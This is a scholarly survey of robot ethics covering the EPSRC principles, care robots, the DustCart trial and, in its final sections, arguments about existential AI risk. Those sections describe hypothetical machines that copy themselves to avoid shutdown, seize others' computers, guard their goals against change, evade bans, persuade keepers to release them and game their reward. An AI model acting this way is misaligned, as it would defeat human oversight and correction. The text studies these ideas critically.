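She may beg the robot to stay because it is her only light. The three laws don't determine whether it should. Self-protection comes last, so the robot can't leave merely to save itself, but it may have to leave to bring help. The mission planners have to decide this beforehand, and they are probably the right people to do so, since they know whether a second robot is available.

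Two of the three laws still begin with "A robot must", which drew criticism. IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) says that the new laws, like Asimov's, are based on the assumption that a robot can make moral decisions. This is unfair to Murphy and Woods's intention, because they held people responsible for a robot's successes and failures. But the robot in the rubble does have to tell a firefighter from a victim, and somebody has to program how it treats each of them. The wording was partly a literary choice. According to CRASAR's post, Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's, although she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws should start over.

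### A research funder's workshop

The British principles came from a meeting in September 2010 organised by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, two public bodies that fund research. Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* describes the EPSRC as the source of most robotics funding in Britain. Unlike the IEEE or the ACM, the EPSRC has no members who agree to a code and can be expelled. It can refuse grants, but the participants did not propose using that power. They wanted to start a discussion, and wrote that their rules were not "hard-and-fast laws".

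Fourteen people signed the result. The roboticists included Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, Kerstin Dautenhahn of the University of Hertfordshire, Paul Newman of Oxford, Darwin Caldwell of the Italian Institute of Technology, and Geoff Pegman, who worked for a robotics company. Joanna Bryson, Margaret Boden and Blay Whitby came from computing and AI. The others included the lawyer Lilian Edwards, the philosopher Tom Sorell, and specialists in media and performance.

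The councils had a practical motive. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls hearing that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that this would severely threaten the economy. Veruggio had feared a similar backlash. Nobody had asked the participants to write anything, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, so they spent much of the last day drafting. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, give each rule in a semi-legal and a plain version. In short form they are:

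1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People, not robots, are responsible. They should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with basic rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
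5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group also agreed on seven messages for roboticists, including "Bad practice hurts us all" and a promise to contact journalists who print errors about robots.

### The reasoning behind the five rules

According to Bryson, the group meant the first three rules to correct Asimov's. A robot can't be guilty of killing, so people should not make robots into tools for killing. It also can't obey in any moral sense, so its makers have to obey the law instead. It has no self to protect, so the safety rule protects people from badly made robots.

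The privacy clause addresses a conflict that the Genoa Roadmap had omitted. Boden and colleagues describe a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. This may help medically, but designers have to balance that benefit against the person's right to privacy and to refuse treatment. The group suggested keeping such data only for a limited time and fitting robots with off-switches.

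On safety, the group mostly wanted to extend existing rules and tests for toys and household appliances to robots. It went beyond existing law on one point, by deleting a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as electric shocks for thieves. Murphy and Woods did want robots to protect themselves, but from stairs and obstacles, so the two proposals don't conflict.

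The transparency rule was the hardest to word. The group had no objection to robot toys that comfort people who can't keep a pet, but a manufacturer could tell someone who had grown attached to a toy that it had needs, and charge for meeting them. The group therefore held that anyone who owns or meets a robot should be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is and what it was made to do. Bar codes or a public database might provide this information. Friedman and Kahn had gone further in 1992, advising designers not to imitate beings with intentions.

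The rule on legal responsibility came from a comparison between cars and pets. Britain registers the keeper of every car but not of dogs or cats, and the group thought robots should be registered like cars. An injured person would then know where to start, though a register wouldn't settle who must pay, since a designer and a user can share the fault. Bryson considered drones an early confirmation of this rule because some countries had begun to require licences for them by 2016.

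### Robots as tools

Most of the other rules depend on describing robots as tools. Boden and colleagues objected to Asimov's laws mainly because those laws give orders to robots, when only the humans who design and use robots can be subject to law. They wrote that if a robot breaks the law, one or more humans are always legally and morally responsible.

Bryson also gives a political reason. The academics at the workshop agreed that the greatest moral danger was people's eagerness to identify with machines, because a company or government could use that eagerness to make a robot look responsible for what its owners had done. Bryson's own view is stricter than the group's. She argues that robots are property and owning a person is wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is a person. On this view, calling robots tools is partly a decision about what people should build.

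Tony Prescott, a psychologist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought the group had made this sound like a plain fact. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, accepts that most current robots are little more than tools. But the group's commentary slides from "robots are tools" to robots being "just tools", which rules out that a robot could also be a companion. He separated what robots are from how people see them, and argued that the principles cover only robots that are mere tools and that people recognise as tools unless the design misleads them. People may also love a mere tool whose nature is obvious, as some Japanese owners seem to have done when they mourned their robot dogs. Worse, engineers might one day build a robot that can suffer and not notice, because they are convinced it is a tool. (Prescott disclosed that he was a director of a company developing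 companion robots.)

Some roboticists had told the group that a companion robot has to deceive people to make them less lonely. Bryson answered that this was a question for experiments, and that people become emotionally involved with fictional characters without being deceived. Prescott's own evidence supports her. He cites a 1944 animation in which viewers saw moving geometric shapes as characters with motives, and points out that people can respond this way while knowing they are watching a cartoon. But this also means that transparency won't prevent attachment, so a company could be honest about its robot and still exploit a lonely owner. The plain version of the rule handles this better than the semi-legal one because it forbids using the illusion of emotions to exploit people, whether or not they are deceived.

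Boden and colleagues recognised that robots might adapt their behaviour and that users might make them do things nobody had foreseen. They concluded that a person would still be responsible, but didn't address the responsibility gap that Matthias had described for learning machines.

A reader raised a similar problem on Winfield's blog in May 2011, when the principles were still a draft. He argued that if designers don't fully determine how a robot pursues its goals, the robot needs ethical standards of its own, and responsibility for its mistakes is spread across many people. Winfield (2011) replied in *Revisiting Asimov* that designers of more autonomous robots must work harder on safety. He said engineers knew reasonably well how to make robots safe, but were far from being able to make them behave ethically. He compared such robots to domestic animals, which we expect to be safe but not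 to make moral judgments.

Comparing robots to dogs works better than comparing them to tools. A dog is not a tool, and it learns and sometimes surprises its owner, yet we hold the owner responsible for keeping it under control. The group's main conclusion can therefore still hold even if Prescott is right about what robots are.

Winfield later changed his view of the robots but not of their makers. In the article *Ethical robots*, he describes a "slow conversion from sceptic to believer" in trying to build ethical machines, and credits his collaborator Michael Fisher with persuading him. His laboratory gave robots an internal simulation of themselves and their surroundings so that they could predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

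### The exception for national security

The first commenter on Winfield's post complained that "national security" can mean anything, so the rule on weapons would permit any military robot. Winfield answered that this was the part he was "least happy with". Armies were already using armed robots, and the group hoped that roboticists who worked on them would accept the other principles instead of rejecting the whole set. He thought it most important to establish that robots designed to kill have no place in civil society. Bryson reports that participants were also persuaded that they would lose influence if they opened with a principle everyone knew to be false.

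The compromise did not help resolve the dispute between Arkin and Sharkey, because it concerns a weapon's purpose and not whether a person decides to fire it. By contrast, the Berlin Statement of Sharkey's committee, quoted in ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, calls it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force in war. Sharkey attacked the British rule directly in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (2017), on ethical, legal and other grounds.

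Even the civilian half of the rule is less clear than Winfield hoped. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, points out that European law already reserves weapons of war for the state, so the rule largely repeats it. If the group also wanted to keep armed robots from the police, that would go beyond the law and should be stated in the rule. Bryson read the rule as covering the police in a note added to her article in 2023. She argued that police may kill only in self-defence, and a robot has no self to defend. But police officers may also shoot to protect other people, so her argument is incomplete.

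### Principles that nobody enforces

The philosopher Vincent Müller complained more broadly that the group had mixed law with ethics. A designer who reads that robots "should" be safe products might think safety is optional, although selling dangerous ones is already illegal. Müller also objected to the phrase "as far as is practicable" in the call to comply with existing laws, because that is not normally an excuse in court. Bryson's account suggests that the overlap with existing law was deliberate. The group wanted to tell the public that robot manufacturers have the same responsibilities as makers of cars or power tools.

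Existing product law may still not cover some of the harm. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, imagines a hospital robot that helps elderly patients to drink and never spills or scalds anyone. Patients who drink more may wet their beds, so staff fit catheters, and some patients never regain control of their bladders. Others fall on the way to the toilet. The robot has worked perfectly, and it is hard to hold any one person responsible. Boddington wanted makers and hospitals to jointly test robots on real wards and agree on who is responsible for what. Murphy and Woods's law on deployment fits this case better than the British rule on products because it covers the people and the robot as one system.

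In April 2016, Britain's main society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to reassess the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that participants voted on 14 proposed changes and comments and adopted nine. They unanimously supported amending the principles through "a thorough and inclusive process". The original group formally published its text the following year with only minor corrections for grammar and consistency. Bryson had argued that policies should be hard to change, or they can't give steady direction. Szollosy (2017), the workshop's rapporteur, wrote in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* that the original group had failed to create anything enduring because it lacked an adequate understanding of what a human being is.

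Bryson, who co-wrote the principles, asked in 2016 whether a web page on which some experts had agreed counted as policy. She decided that it did, and gave Winfield much of the credit for keeping the principles in public view. She wanted them to become law but had not found out how to make that happen.

The best evidence of the principles' influence comes from Winfield's own university, the University of the West of England, which had an interest in showing it. In *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, submitted to a national assessment of research, the university said the principles had prompted the working group behind BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics, and had led to Winfield's later work on IEEE standards. This shows that the principles affected other documents, which is a real achievement for a few days' work, but not that any company built a robot differently because of them.

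The idea of robots as tools has lasted. The Robotics Growth Partnership, a committee of experts appointed by the British government, described smart machines in its *Smart Machines Strategy 2035* (2025) as "collaboratively networked tools" that act semi-independently. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) also treats robots as tools, but supports workplace rules against abusing them because abuse harms trust and safety among people. This answers part of Prescott's objection without giving robots rights.

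*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) describes a transparent robot as one whose movements let people understand its goals, and suggests modelling the robot's design on human behaviour to achieve this. A robot that looks at a cup before reaching for it is easier to work beside, but it also seems more like a person, which is what the British group worried about.

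Researchers are still writing principles. The University of Bristol's *Designing Responsibility* project, scheduled to run from November 2025 to April 2026, aimed to develop some for environmental robots. Robots already patrol public spaces and care for people in homes for the elderly, and *Embodied AI* (2025) goes further than principles, recommending mandatory testing and certification and clearer liability rules. Boden and colleagues had also wanted every robot tested before sale, but they left it to others to require the tests.

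## Robots in care and on the street: the IEEE special issue of 2011

In March 2011, *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* published its first special issue on roboethics. Most of its seven articles are about robots that might look after people or share a street with them. People's attachment to robots is a main subject of the issue. The British group that met in 2010 had already worried that a company might exploit someone's attachment to a robot toy.

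The guest editors, Veruggio and colleagues, expected robots to work as nurses, caregivers and domestic workers, and to learn the tastes and habits of the people they served. They thought this would raise questions that existing law and ethics could not fully answer. They had many submissions and little space, so they favoured broad articles for readers new to the subject. Thomas Powers, who had earlier considered a Kantian machine, proposed developing ethical robots in small steps and justifying each step ethically. Peter Asaro wrote about crimes committed with remotely controlled robots, where several countries' laws may apply at once. Fiorella Operto contributed a short history of roboethics.

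### Robots that coach and comfort

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly by interacting with them rather than by lifting or carrying them. It might coach a stroke patient through exercises, keep a person with dementia company, or help an autistic child practise social skills. In *Ethical Principles for Socially Assistive Robotics*, Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2011) examined these robots using four principles from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They applied the principles from the viewpoints of the user, the caregiver and the user's peers.

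Suppose a clinic lends a stroke patient a robot that encourages her to exercise her arm. She should be able to tell it to stop, and her arm should improve. The clinic also has to consider whether she will be upset when it takes the robot back, and whether poorer patients can also get one. Her husband might be glad of the rest, or might start leaving her alone with the robot for longer.

Deception is hard to avoid because designers can deceive people without meaning to. A robot in a white coat with a stethoscope may look medically competent when it isn't. A patient might then follow its advice because of how it looks, even if nobody has told her anything false.

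### The argument about old people and children

Noel Sharkey, the critic of armed robots, and Amanda Sharkey, both of the University of Sheffield, wrote the issue's main article on care. They began by conceding that people see human qualities in dolls, statues and even the fronts of cars, and that it would be absurd to condemn every design that encourages this. They objected only when the illusion was likely to leave someone worse off.

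They argued that this was most likely with the very old and the very young. Psychologists had found that people attribute a mind to an object more readily when it resembles a person or animal, when its behaviour is hard to predict, and when they are lonely. Babies seek human contact from birth, and old people are often lonely. Neither a baby nor someone with Alzheimer's disease is likely to understand how a robot works.

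An old woman who believes her robot pet needs her may neglect herself to look after it. The Sharkeys had indirect evidence for this from care homes that gave dolls to residents with dementia. Care workers reported that some residents put the doll's interests before their own, as a parent would with a baby. Some relatives and staff also found the practice demeaning. The Sharkeys conceded that a robot might be less humiliating than a doll, since people can see it as a clever gadget.

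They also feared that robots would reduce human contact, either because a resident might prefer the robot to other people or because her family might visit less, thinking she had company. Fewer family visits seem more worrying, because the resident has not chosen them. *Granny and the robots* lists six concerns about care robots, including loss of human contact, privacy, and personal liberty, and the feeling of being treated as an object. Even a robot that works well can reduce the autonomy of a care home resident, because unlike a shopper, she may have nowhere else to go if she dislikes it.

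The Sharkeys were much more critical of robots for babies. An adult talking to a small child constantly judges what the child has understood and adjusts her words. They doubted that anyone could write rules for a robot to do this. A baby would probably find a responsive robot irresistible, but might learn little from it about the give and take of human relationships. Robots are also more predictable than people, and children might come to prefer that.

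Companies in Japan and South Korea were already developing robots to watch over children. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, acknowledged that nobody was yet promoting them for total childcare but thought this was "on the cards". They also asked whether a robot should be allowed to restrain a child, and who would be responsible if it did.

The psychological evidence that robot nannies would harm children was weak. Some writers compared them to the artificial mothers in experiments on young monkeys, which grew up with severe social problems. But those monkeys had no other company early in life, and few parents would leave a child with a machine all day. Paweł Łichocki, Peter Kahn and Aude Billard, who surveyed the field for the issue, called the effects on children unknown. They were more concerned that laws against mistreating children did not cover care by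 a robot. They also warned that building ethics into robot nannies could do harm by making the robots more widespread.

The Sharkeys thought that children with secure relationships and good social skills might benefit from some contact with robots, especially if they learned how people make robots and how a living animal differs from a pretend one. They concluded that robot companions could benefit old people despite the risks, but were more likely to harm babies.

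### Paro and the studies of autistic children

The best-known evidence of benefit came from Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal. Takanori Shibata, who had spoken at the roboethics committee's first workshop in 2005, designed it for therapy. His team used it with old people in institutions and children in hospital wards. They reported that it improved people's moods, lowered their stress, and led them to talk more to each other and their caretakers. Some effects on old people lasted more than a year. A pilot study suggested that sessions with Paro improved patterns of brain activity in people with dementia.

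Paro's testers had an interest in its success, but their results still count against the simplest version of the Sharkeys' argument, that a robot inevitably replaces human company. The robot seal gave people something to talk about. However, a therapy session brings people together anyway, and it doesn't show what would happen if a care home used Paro to manage with fewer staff. Noel Sharkey thought robot companions left old people as isolated as before and misled them about the relationship.

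In one study, autistic children played with a humanoid robot over several weeks while a hidden operator made it copy their movements. The children became more spontaneous and playful. Some also approached the investigator, sat briefly on his or her lap, or tried to communicate in simple words. The researchers could not tell whether these skills lasted after the sessions.

Another robot blew bubbles but did not behave socially, and the children still interacted more with their caregivers. This suggests that a robot may not need to imitate feelings to be useful, and one that doesn't would avoid much of the problem of deception. In both studies, though, an adult was in the room, so the evidence supports robots that help people interact with each other, while the Sharkeys mostly objected to robots that replace people. The same robot can do either, depending on how the family or institution uses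 it.

Critics also asked whether it was right to encourage an autistic child to form an emotional bond with a machine that has no emotions. Kerstin Dautenhahn, who had signed the British principles, and her colleague Iain Werry asked in reply whether such concerns were relevant from the child's perspective. This fairly challenges people who worry about authenticity on someone else's behalf, but a child may also have an interest in not losing a companion when a research project ends.

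### Is it all right to throw away a robot dog?

Peter Kahn had argued with Batya Friedman in 1992 that computers should not imitate beings with intentions. He later helped to study how people responded to a machine that did, Sony's robot dog AIBO. Three studies compared how children behaved towards AIBO, and what they thought of it, with their responses to another dog:

- a stuffed toy dog
- a living dog
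- a mechanical toy dog that was not a robot

A fourth study analysed what AIBO owners and enthusiasts wrote in online discussion forums. Of the forum members, 75% described AIBO as a piece of technology, 48% as lifelike, 60% as having mental states, and 59% as a social being. If the percentages refer to the same group, at least 34% described it as both technology and a social being. These members evidently treated AIBO as a companion even though they knew it was a machine, so the British rule on transparency would probably not have prevented their attachment.

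The studies' results differed on moral standing, which roughly means that AIBO matters morally in its own right. Forum users attributed it to AIBO in only 12% of their postings, for example by writing that it had rights or deserved respect. In the comparison with a living dog, 76% of the children attributed moral standing to AIBO and 86% to the dog.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured moral standing. They asked the children five questions, two of which were whether it would be all right to throw AIBO in the garbage, or to destroy it, if they no longer liked it. The researchers counted "not OK" as a sign of moral standing, but a child could give the same answer about an expensive computer because destroying it would be wasteful. This objection appears in the survey itself, although Kahn had worked on the studies.

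The forum figure may be too low for the opposite reason. The children answered direct questions, but the forum members chose their own subjects, and a person writing about a flat battery may never mention AIBO's rights. The groups also differed in age and in why they were interested in AIBO. The two percentages therefore don't show that children care more about robots than adults do. A better study would ask both groups the same questions about AIBO, about a living dog, and about an expensive object that nobody thinks has feelings.

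Chatbots have since made attachment to machines much easier to study. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people. This is what one would expect from the Sharkeys' argument about human contact. But the researchers did not control how long people used the chatbot, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more often. The trial also provides little evidence about babies, or about robots that an old person can hold.

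Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) returned to the subject of deception and still judged it by the harm it caused. They suggested legislation to prevent that harm and a way to assess robots intended for sensitive uses. This goes further than their 2011 article, which mainly identified the risks.

### A rubbish robot in Peccioli

The debate on care was mostly about future machines, but the issue also described DustCart, a robot that had already worked among the public. From 15 June to 7 August 2010, it collected household rubbish in Peccioli, a small medieval town in Tuscany where about a quarter of the people were over 65. Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011) called the town one of the first places to use a robot for a public service in the street instead of just demonstrating it. Several of them, including Paolo Dario, a founding chair of the roboethics committee, worked at the university institute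 that had developed the robot.

A resident called a free telephone number, and a computer system assigned a DustCart robot and texted the resident its arrival time. The robot drove itself to the door, where the resident used a touch screen to open its bin and choose between paper, plastic and unsorted waste. The robot then carried the bag to a discharge site while operators watched from a control station.

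The route was only about 300 metres long, but it ran through the busiest part of town, on streets still open to cars. The organisers marked out a lane for the robot and put up signs to warn drivers. In 47 days DustCart made 382 collections, travelled 114.6 kilometres and carried 560.3 kilograms of rubbish without an accident. It averaged about eight collections a day and a kilogram and a half per load. This is a good safety record for a first trial, but the robot had its own lane and constant supervision, so the trial doesn't show how safe DustCart would be in ordinary traffic.

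Italian law had no category for a machine like DustCart. The highway code of 1992 defines a vehicle as a machine "guided by man", and DustCart had no driver, so it couldn't have the compulsory insurance for road vehicles. The institute paid about €800 to extend its own research insurance, which still did not cover damage to the robot. The robot's cameras also recorded people in the street who had not agreed to take part. The organisers put up signs about the cameras, as the privacy law required.

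These arrangements worked for one summer, but a company could not have built a business on them. *On Robots and Insurance* (Bertolini, Salvini and colleagues, 2016) explains that insurers set prices based on how likely an accident is and how much it would cost. Nobody had those figures for a rubbish robot, so the premium for the trial was not calculated from the risk. This is also a practical problem for Andreas Matthias's proposal to use insurance when nobody is to blame for what a learning machine does. Insurers need accident data to price the risk, but few robots will be on the street to provide it without insurance.

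The legal definition remained in force after the robot went out of use. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles*, Italy's highway code still described vehicles as guided by man in 2026, although the country had introduced other rules to support automated transport.

The organisers also worked hard to get people to accept DustCart. They held two public meetings, one to explain the project and one to teach people how to use the robot, and ran a press campaign. Some doubtful residents changed their minds when someone reminded them of Oscar, a dustman who used to come with his truck when people called him. The town had worked with the institute on research since 1995, so its people were more used to experiments than most.

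Salvini and colleagues concluded that the inhabitants had accepted the robot because it did something useful. That may be true of its users, but they were only 35 of about 110 homes and businesses in the area, and they had volunteered. The team acknowledged that the trial was too short to reveal problems such as vandalism. The trial also caused traffic congestion, because the streets were too narrow for both cars and a robot lane. The team did not find out what the town's dustmen would think of a permanent robot.

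### What the issue left out

The omission of dustmen is typical of the special issue. Łichocki, Kahn and Billard left unemployment out of their survey for lack of space, adding that it belonged to an old debate about machines replacing human labour. Although the debate is old, the designers of a rubbish robot are well placed to find out whose work it will replace, and how.

Veruggio and colleagues left military robots and biorobotics, which includes joining machines to the human body, for later issues because they thought these topics needed deeper analysis. The survey still discusses armed robots at length. The editors excluded a robot's own ethics because they considered it "speculative" at the time.

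The survey also deliberately left out whether robots might one day claim rights, whether people could keep sentient robots as slaves, and whether someone might build robots "capable of annihilating mankind". It referred readers to other works on these subjects, and did not argue that the concerns were mistaken or estimate how likely any of these outcomes was.

The survey's conclusion suggests why roboticists rarely went further. Ethics committees check how an experiment treats its participants, but research papers seldom consider what an invention may do to society years later. The survey's explanation was that the worst consequences seemed speculative and remote, and that engineers expected politicians to deal with them. It nonetheless held engineers responsible for the ethical consequences of what they create, and said that robotics research was not meeting that responsibility.

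## Existential risk and the AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

Łichocki, Kahn and Billard omitted machines that might wipe out humanity from their 2011 survey, and the Genoa Roadmap looked only ten years ahead. Others had been writing about such machines since the 1950s, mostly outside the engineering societies. Some of them came to call the danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Several of them thought machine ethics would do little to reduce it. In 2008 the president of the AAAI asked a panel of AI researchers to examine these fears.

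### An explosion of intelligence

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He had written in 1959 that the explosion might lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

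Whether an explosion happens depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first redesign adds 10% to a machine's original ability, and each later redesign adds k times as much as the one before. If k is 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and never total more than 20%. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something stops it, such as a shortage of hardware. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute in California, compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which a small change determines whether the chain reaction dies out or grows. Good's argument shows that an explosion is conceivable, but not that k is high enough to cause one.

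Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought such fears to a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot that makes more robots can get out of control. He thought computers would be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. His essay appeared in *Wired* in April, and by July Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, reported that it was "getting a lot of buzz".

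Joy also described two ways people could lose control without an explosion or a rebellion. The first came from a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, which Joy quoted with some discomfort. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so heavily that turning them off would be suicide. This is close to the placid decline that Clarke had found in Asimov's later novels. In the second, which came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, companies run by robots compete for matter, energy and space until people can't afford to live, though Moravec thought taxes could support people for a long time.

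Joy wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He knew this would be harder with robotics because companies were developing it for profit. Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks, and scientists and engineers would need a strong code of conduct, like a doctor's oath, and the courage to report violations. Such a code would go well beyond the ACM's, under which members are expected to evaluate risks but don't have to stop working on a whole technology.

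The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom also worried about extinction but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued for building a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom thought that people would eventually build one anyway, and that a friendly one could protect them from nanotechnology.

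Bostrom's reasoning can be expressed with two probabilities, the chance n that nanotechnology destroys humanity and the chance s that superintelligence does. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both with probability (1 − n)(1 − s). If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the probability is 1 − s, which is higher. But this treats s as fixed. If n is 10% and more years of safety research would reduce s from 30% to 20%, waiting gives a 72% chance of survival (0.9 × 0.8) and hurrying gives 70%. The case for speed therefore depends on how much people would learn in the extra time, which Bostrom did not estimate.

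### From a harmless goal to a disaster

The full argument for existential risk from AI has roughly these steps:

1. People will eventually build a machine that is as good as they are at designing machines.
2. It will improve itself, or design successors, until it is far more capable than people.
3. A capable machine can have almost any goal, so it won't necessarily care about people.
4. Almost any goal gives it reasons to preserve that goal, stay switched on and acquire resources.
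5. People need the same resources and will be unable to stop it.
6. The result will be a disaster unless its designers gave it the right goal at the start.

Good supplied the first two steps. Bostrom added that the second step might take days rather than years, because reaching human-level AI looked much harder than going from there to superintelligence. He gave no measurement to support this.

For the third step, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that such a machine would neither hate nor love people, but could use their atoms for something else. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2012, pointed to a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent that works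 with any goal. The model shows that great intelligence and a strange goal can go together, but not how often they would in machines that people build for their own purposes and train on human behaviour.

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, developed the fourth step. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, where Ronald Arkin had just suggested that some listeners might prefer a talk about chess machines to one about military robots. Omohundro answered that even a chess robot could be dangerous, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

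He defined an intelligent system as one that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. One useful action is to improve its own software, since a game-playing robot that plays better will win more games for the rest of its existence. If programmers forbid this, the robot looks for a way around the ban, perhaps by building a second machine to do the forbidden work.

A robot that changes itself has to avoid changing its goal by accident, so it has reason to state the goal precisely. Omohundro expected it to use a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. An agent without consistent preferences can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in a circle without ending up better off.

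The robot will also protect its goal from change. Yampolskiy and Fox illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Omohundro allows a few odd exceptions, such as a machine that might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its rivals know, to deter them.

The same reasoning leads to self-protection. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off, and there is a 50% chance that it will be switched off. Its expected number of wins is 500. Copying itself to another computer takes time in which it could have won ten games, but cuts the risk to 10%, which raises the expected number to 890. A robot that counts only wins will make the copy, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its owner. It will also take other people's computers, because more computing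 power wins more games.

Real chess programs did none of this in 2008, because they chose only among legal moves and had no information about plugs or owners. In the blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, interprets Omohundro as describing existing kinds of AI. This is only partly fair, because he included all the systems his audience had discussed, but only once they became powerful enough. His argument applies to a machine that understands the world beyond the chessboard and can act in it.

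Even then, the tendencies depend on the goal. A robot that had to win one game by noon would gain much less from stealing computers, and its designers could also make it value obeying a shutdown order. The theorem behind utility functions describes a perfectly consistent agent, but doesn't prove that real machines will become one. People mostly get by with inconsistent preferences all their lives. Omohundro's argument is therefore a good reason for designers to check for these tendencies, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable.

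The fifth step depends on a large gap in ability between one machine and everybody else. Bostrom thought a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might still persuade its keepers to release it. His evidence was an informal game in which Yudkowsky played the machine and used typed messages to persuade people playing the guard to let him out. Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversations, so the game shows little more than that some people can be persuaded.

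### A machine that maximises pleasure

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm tried to show that the sixth step would remain difficult even if designers gave the machine a kind goal instead of paperclips. They asked readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the clay servant in Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. The genie has enormous power and no common sense, and it will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe. They then considered what would happen if the principle was to maximise human pleasure.

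The genie, or a machine like it, needs an exact definition of pleasure. Neuroscientists have found that a sensation is pleasant only because small regions of the brain add a "pleasure gloss" to it. The designers could therefore tell the machine to maximize the activity of these regions in every human brain.

The machine compares ways to raise the total. It could give people better health, more interesting work and more time with their friends, but these take many resources, and people would still feel the pleasure only some of the time. Or it could use drugs or brain surgery to keep the activity at its maximum during one sensation that takes few resources to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. The second plan scores higher. It also ends friendship, work and curiosity, which the designers never told the machine to count.

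Muehlhauser and Helm found similar problems with the obvious fixes. If pleasure means any reward signal, including one in a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to its maximum. If the goal is to minimise suffering, the machine could painlessly kill everyone. People's desires conflict, so a machine told to satisfy them might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

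A much simpler machine can make the same kind of mistake. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The designers should have made a clean floor the goal. But an owner will soon notice the mess and can switch the vacuum cleaner off. The pleasure machine is dangerous only if it can also prevent people from correcting it.

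A superintelligence that knew what its designers meant would not necessarily do it. Bostrom suggested that people could ask the machine to work out the real intention behind a request. But Yampolskiy and Fox explain that a machine may predict people's answers to moral questions perfectly and still have no motive to act on them, so its designers must first get it to care about what they meant. Language models usually interpret ordinary requests with common sense, which weakens one part of the genie story. But this doesn't show whether a much more powerful system would act on that understanding when another action scored higher.

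Another reply is to avoid maximising. A machine that had to make people reasonably happy and then stop would gain little from brain surgery. This would remove much of the pressure towards extreme plans, but perhaps not all of it, because a machine designed to reach a modest target with as much certainty as possible could still use extra resources and power.

Muehlhauser and Helm preferred to base the goal on what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Yudkowsky had proposed this for all of humanity in 2004 and called it "coherent extrapolated volition". The plan to leave everyone on the ground would presumably score badly under such a goal, since few people would choose it after reflection. But Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that nobody knew whose values to include, whether they would converge, or how to calculate any of this.

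### Their case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy and Fox complained that most papers on machine ethics argued about which school of ethics to program into a machine, and that this work had brought no real progress. They also thought it addressed the wrong machines, those with roughly human intelligence or less. Muehlhauser and Helm examined the methods one by one.

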